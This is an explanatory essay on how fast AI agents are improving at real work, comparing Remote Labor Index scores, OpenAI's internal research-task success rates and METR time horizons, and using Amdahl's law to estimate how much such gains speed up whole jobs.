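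*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project to show how uneven such progress might be. In the example, AI advances in 18 months from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and better AI makes research ten times as productive over the period. The first half of the advance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The halfway point also depends on the scale used to measure capability in the model, which has no natural unit.

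Some people think the recent acceleration will be temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argued that companies had been scaling up expensive new methods from very small beginnings. Reinforcement learning fits this description. Ord found that companies could at first increase it enormously at little cost. Popst also pointed out that progress on Epoch AI's index sped up at least eighteen months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. That is a good argument against crediting AI with the 2024 acceleration, but a weaker one against METR's finding, which concerns a further acceleration after October 2025.

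METR found no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times during the investigation. Slower growth in compute is a more serious possibility over six years. In the formula from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, software research also depends on compute, so a compute slowdown would hold back AI progress both directly and by slowing that research.

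Suppose λ and β are equal, and compute for both training and experiments grows four-fold a year. Software efficiency eventually grows four-fold a year too, so effective compute grows sixteen-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, software efficiency would eventually slow to doubling each year. Effective compute would then grow four-fold a year, and a sixteen-fold gain would take two years.

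## Paid work and research work: what a sixteen-fold gain changes in practice

On one test of paid work, AI agents made a sixteen-fold gain in about a year. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. An employer who relied on the newer agent would still need people to redo more than half of the projects. OpenAI's records of its own research also show large gains, but how much these gains speed up a whole job depends heavily on the parts that agents can't do.

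### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analyses. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gathered 550 examples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept the 240 that were complete and suitable for testing. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

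An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators vote on each project, with an agreement rate of 94.4%. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The test leaves out jobs that involve physical work, conversations with the client or a long wait for results, so freelance work as a whole is probably harder to automate than the scores suggest.

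Manus was the leading agent when the index came out. Scale Labs looked at why agents failed and found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failures and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Some videos ended too early, and a common fault was that a house's design changed from one picture to the next.

AI did far better that autumn on GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that take an expert four to seven hours. Experts graded the answers without knowing which came from AI, and One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that the human answers won only narrowly. An AI that already wins nearly half its comparisons can't win sixteen times as many. The sixteen-fold gain was possible on the Remote Labor Index only because agents started close to zero.

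### Sixteen times the successes, but over half the failures remain

The published scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 6 (2.5%) | 99 (41.3%) | 16.5-fold rise |
| Odds of success | 1 to 39 | 1 to 1.4 | about 27-fold rise |
| Projects failed | 234 (97.5%) | 141 (58.7%) | 1.7-fold fall |

The first row suits someone who sells AI work and gets paid for each success. A manager who has to redo every failure will care more about the last row. With the 2025 agent, the manager's staff would do 234 of the 240 projects themselves, and with the 2026 agent they would do 141. If the projects were all the same size, the same staff could finish about 1.7 times as many with the 2026 agent, though time spent checking its work would reduce that gain.

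The figure of 16.5 is also fragile because it depends on only six successes in 2025. The gain would have been 11-fold if the evaluators had accepted nine projects, and 33-fold if they had accepted three.

Successes doubled about every three months over this period, but one more doubling would take the automation rate to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%. Successes can therefore rise at most another 2.4-fold, while the odds of success have no upper limit. If the odds rose another 27-fold over the next thirteen months, agents would complete about 95% of the projects. Successes would have risen only 2.3-fold, but failures would have fallen 12-fold, so the manager would benefit far more from the second period than from the first.

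Checking the work is a skilled job. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The index's developers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave the model 6.3%. Measured from the original 2.5%, the gain would have been seven-fold by the AI judge's score, compared with 2.5-fold by the human one. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

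One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an evaluator could misjudge the work. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator would discover this only by opening the model file in the right program, and AI agents are still weak at using such programs.

### How much came from bigger budgets

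Most of the gain came in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%, and the Center for AI Safety's July update put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Scale Labs later recorded 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest score until Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* nearly doubled it to 41.3%.

The agents also got more resources. At launch each could spend up to $30 on a project. By July each had up to 24 hours per project, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The budget was normally $50, but Fable 5 had $150 because it cost more to run.

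If every attempt had used its whole budget, each accepted project would have cost $1,200 at launch and about $950 with Fable 5. The success rate rose more than six-fold, but this upper limit on the cost of an accepted project fell by only a fifth. Actual costs were lower, since most projects finished within their budgets. The professionals' average price was about $633. A single AI attempt cost less than that, but a client couldn't assume that an accepted project would too.

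The sixteen-fold rise in successes doesn't mean that agents can do projects sixteen times as long. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on these projects. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. They still couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, though a skilled person can do both quickly.

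### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has measured how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than benchmark tasks are, because the researchers needed the results. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in successes | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
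| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |

Progress was faster on the longer tasks if we count successes but slower if we count failures. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in seven months. At those rates, a sixteen-fold gain in the odds would take 15 to 19 months.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users). The odds of success were therefore 11 times as high for monitoring as for inference code, a much larger difference than seven months of progress made. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication,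 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and OpenAI warns that this could explain part of the improvement. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and inference code, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at October's rates. If three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, the same agents would succeed 66% of the time. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents more ambitious work, which would hold the success rate down as the models improved. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in the mix of tasks.

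Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that in October, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once.

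A researcher with sixteen agents is less than sixteen times as productive as one working alone. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest, and some of the growth in experiments came from more computing power. Agents also still need supervision. In the months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

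A survey of 101 of OpenAI's research staff suggests a more modest gain from coding agents. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months. If six people with agents do about as much as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

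In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a job AI can finish in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

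Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, because researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible and agents' tools sometimes break. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

Some of the gap may exist because METR times newcomers, who may need up to ten times as long as experts. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe such experts, correcting for the full ten-fold difference would reduce the gaps to about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. Naam acknowledges this difference but points out that it is too small to explain the whole gap.

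A constant 33-fold gap would delay the benchmark forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months, but it would not change the rate of growth. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He found that between June and October the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October suggest that the answer depends on how reliable the agent has to be. The next table shows METR's formula fitted to the two groups of tasks, assuming they last 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

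| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real research tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark. At 80% success, it grew at about the pace of the eighteen-month rule, which supports Naam. But the 80% figures extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so small errors change them a lot. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the last row would show 24 minutes and a doubling time of less than eight months.

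METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents score substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap is well within that range. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other subjects, so it has less reason than Naam to expect slow growth.

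Benjamin Todd made a similar argument in *the most important graph in ai right*, before Naam's article appeared. He noted that METR had rated its tasks for messiness, and that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. He concluded that AI would still reach messy work, but later. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, the kind of work in OpenAI's data.

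The Remote Labor Index is better evidence against Naam's claim of slow growth. Its projects come from paying clients, people judge the results, and every model gets the same projects, so nobody can raise the score by choosing easier work. The success rate still rose sixteen-fold in about a year. But the projects come with every file the agent needs, and the agent never has to ask the client a question or learn how a particular company does things. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, have to work with a large body of existing code and with colleagues' unstated expectations.

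Other writers start from what they see in the economy. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, when AI could supposedly do many hour-long tasks. Richard Hanania prefers market data to benchmarks for the same reason. His *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated benchmark trends to conclude that highly advanced AI would arrive very soon.

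### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. The arithmetic that limits a program shared among several processors also applies to an office:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes the coding sixteen times as fast. The coding now takes 1¼ hours and the other work still takes 20, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 21¼ hours, about 1.9 times as fast as before.

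| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part 16 times as fast | That part 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 9-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 14-fold | 91-fold |
| 100% | 16-fold | 1,000-fold |

Another sixteen-fold gain in coding speed would hardly help this researcher, because nearly all the remaining time goes to other work. Extending the original gain from half the job to 80% of it would more than double the overall speed. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' time.

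Success rates limit the gain in a similar way. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to explain a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 25%, the researcher spends an average of 2 hours 35 minutes per task, a saving of only 14%. At 46% the average is just under two hours, and at 79% it is just under one. Even a perfect agent would make the researcher only nine times as fast, because explaining and checking would still take 20 minutes. If the agent's mistakes are hard to spot, as TechRadar says they often are at OpenAI, the checking will take longer.

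The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they may do more of whatever becomes easier. *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes how Ethan Mollick gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data and asked it to reproduce the findings. The model converted the statistical code into another programming language and reported that the results held up, and Mollick found the same in spot checks. Researchers rarely have time to check published studies this way, so a calculation of hours saved would miss the benefit of having the check done at all. Mollick still doesn't expect AI to replace professors soon, because teaching, research and administration involve many different tasks and AI is good at only some of them.

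### How long the last human steps will last

The human share of a job may shrink slowly. METR says that even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. Mollick also doubts that AI can easily replace whole jobs as long as it can't handle complex human interaction. By Amdahl's law, AI could become a thousand times as fast at half of a job and only double the output of the whole. Raising the share that AI can do may mean changing who approves decisions, how a company divides its work and what its customers will accept, and a new model doesn't by itself speed up any of these changes.

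People who expect much larger effects are thinking of the bottom rows of the table. If AI does its part a thousand times as fast, automating 95% of a job makes the whole job 20 times as fast, and automating the last 5% makes it another 50 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from that last 5%, and a forecaster who looked only at the modest speed-ups before then would not expect it. AI research could reach that point sooner than most work, since AI companies can change their own procedures without waiting for customers or regulators. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress within a year.

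Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it had happened by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed development. He also warns against planning for a single date, because a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can shift the forecast by years. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it reached its earlier goal, an automated "research intern", by September 2026.

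Some of the remaining human work is deciding what to try. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named. Another researcher thought people were still better at coming up with ideas, but had no confidence that this would last long.
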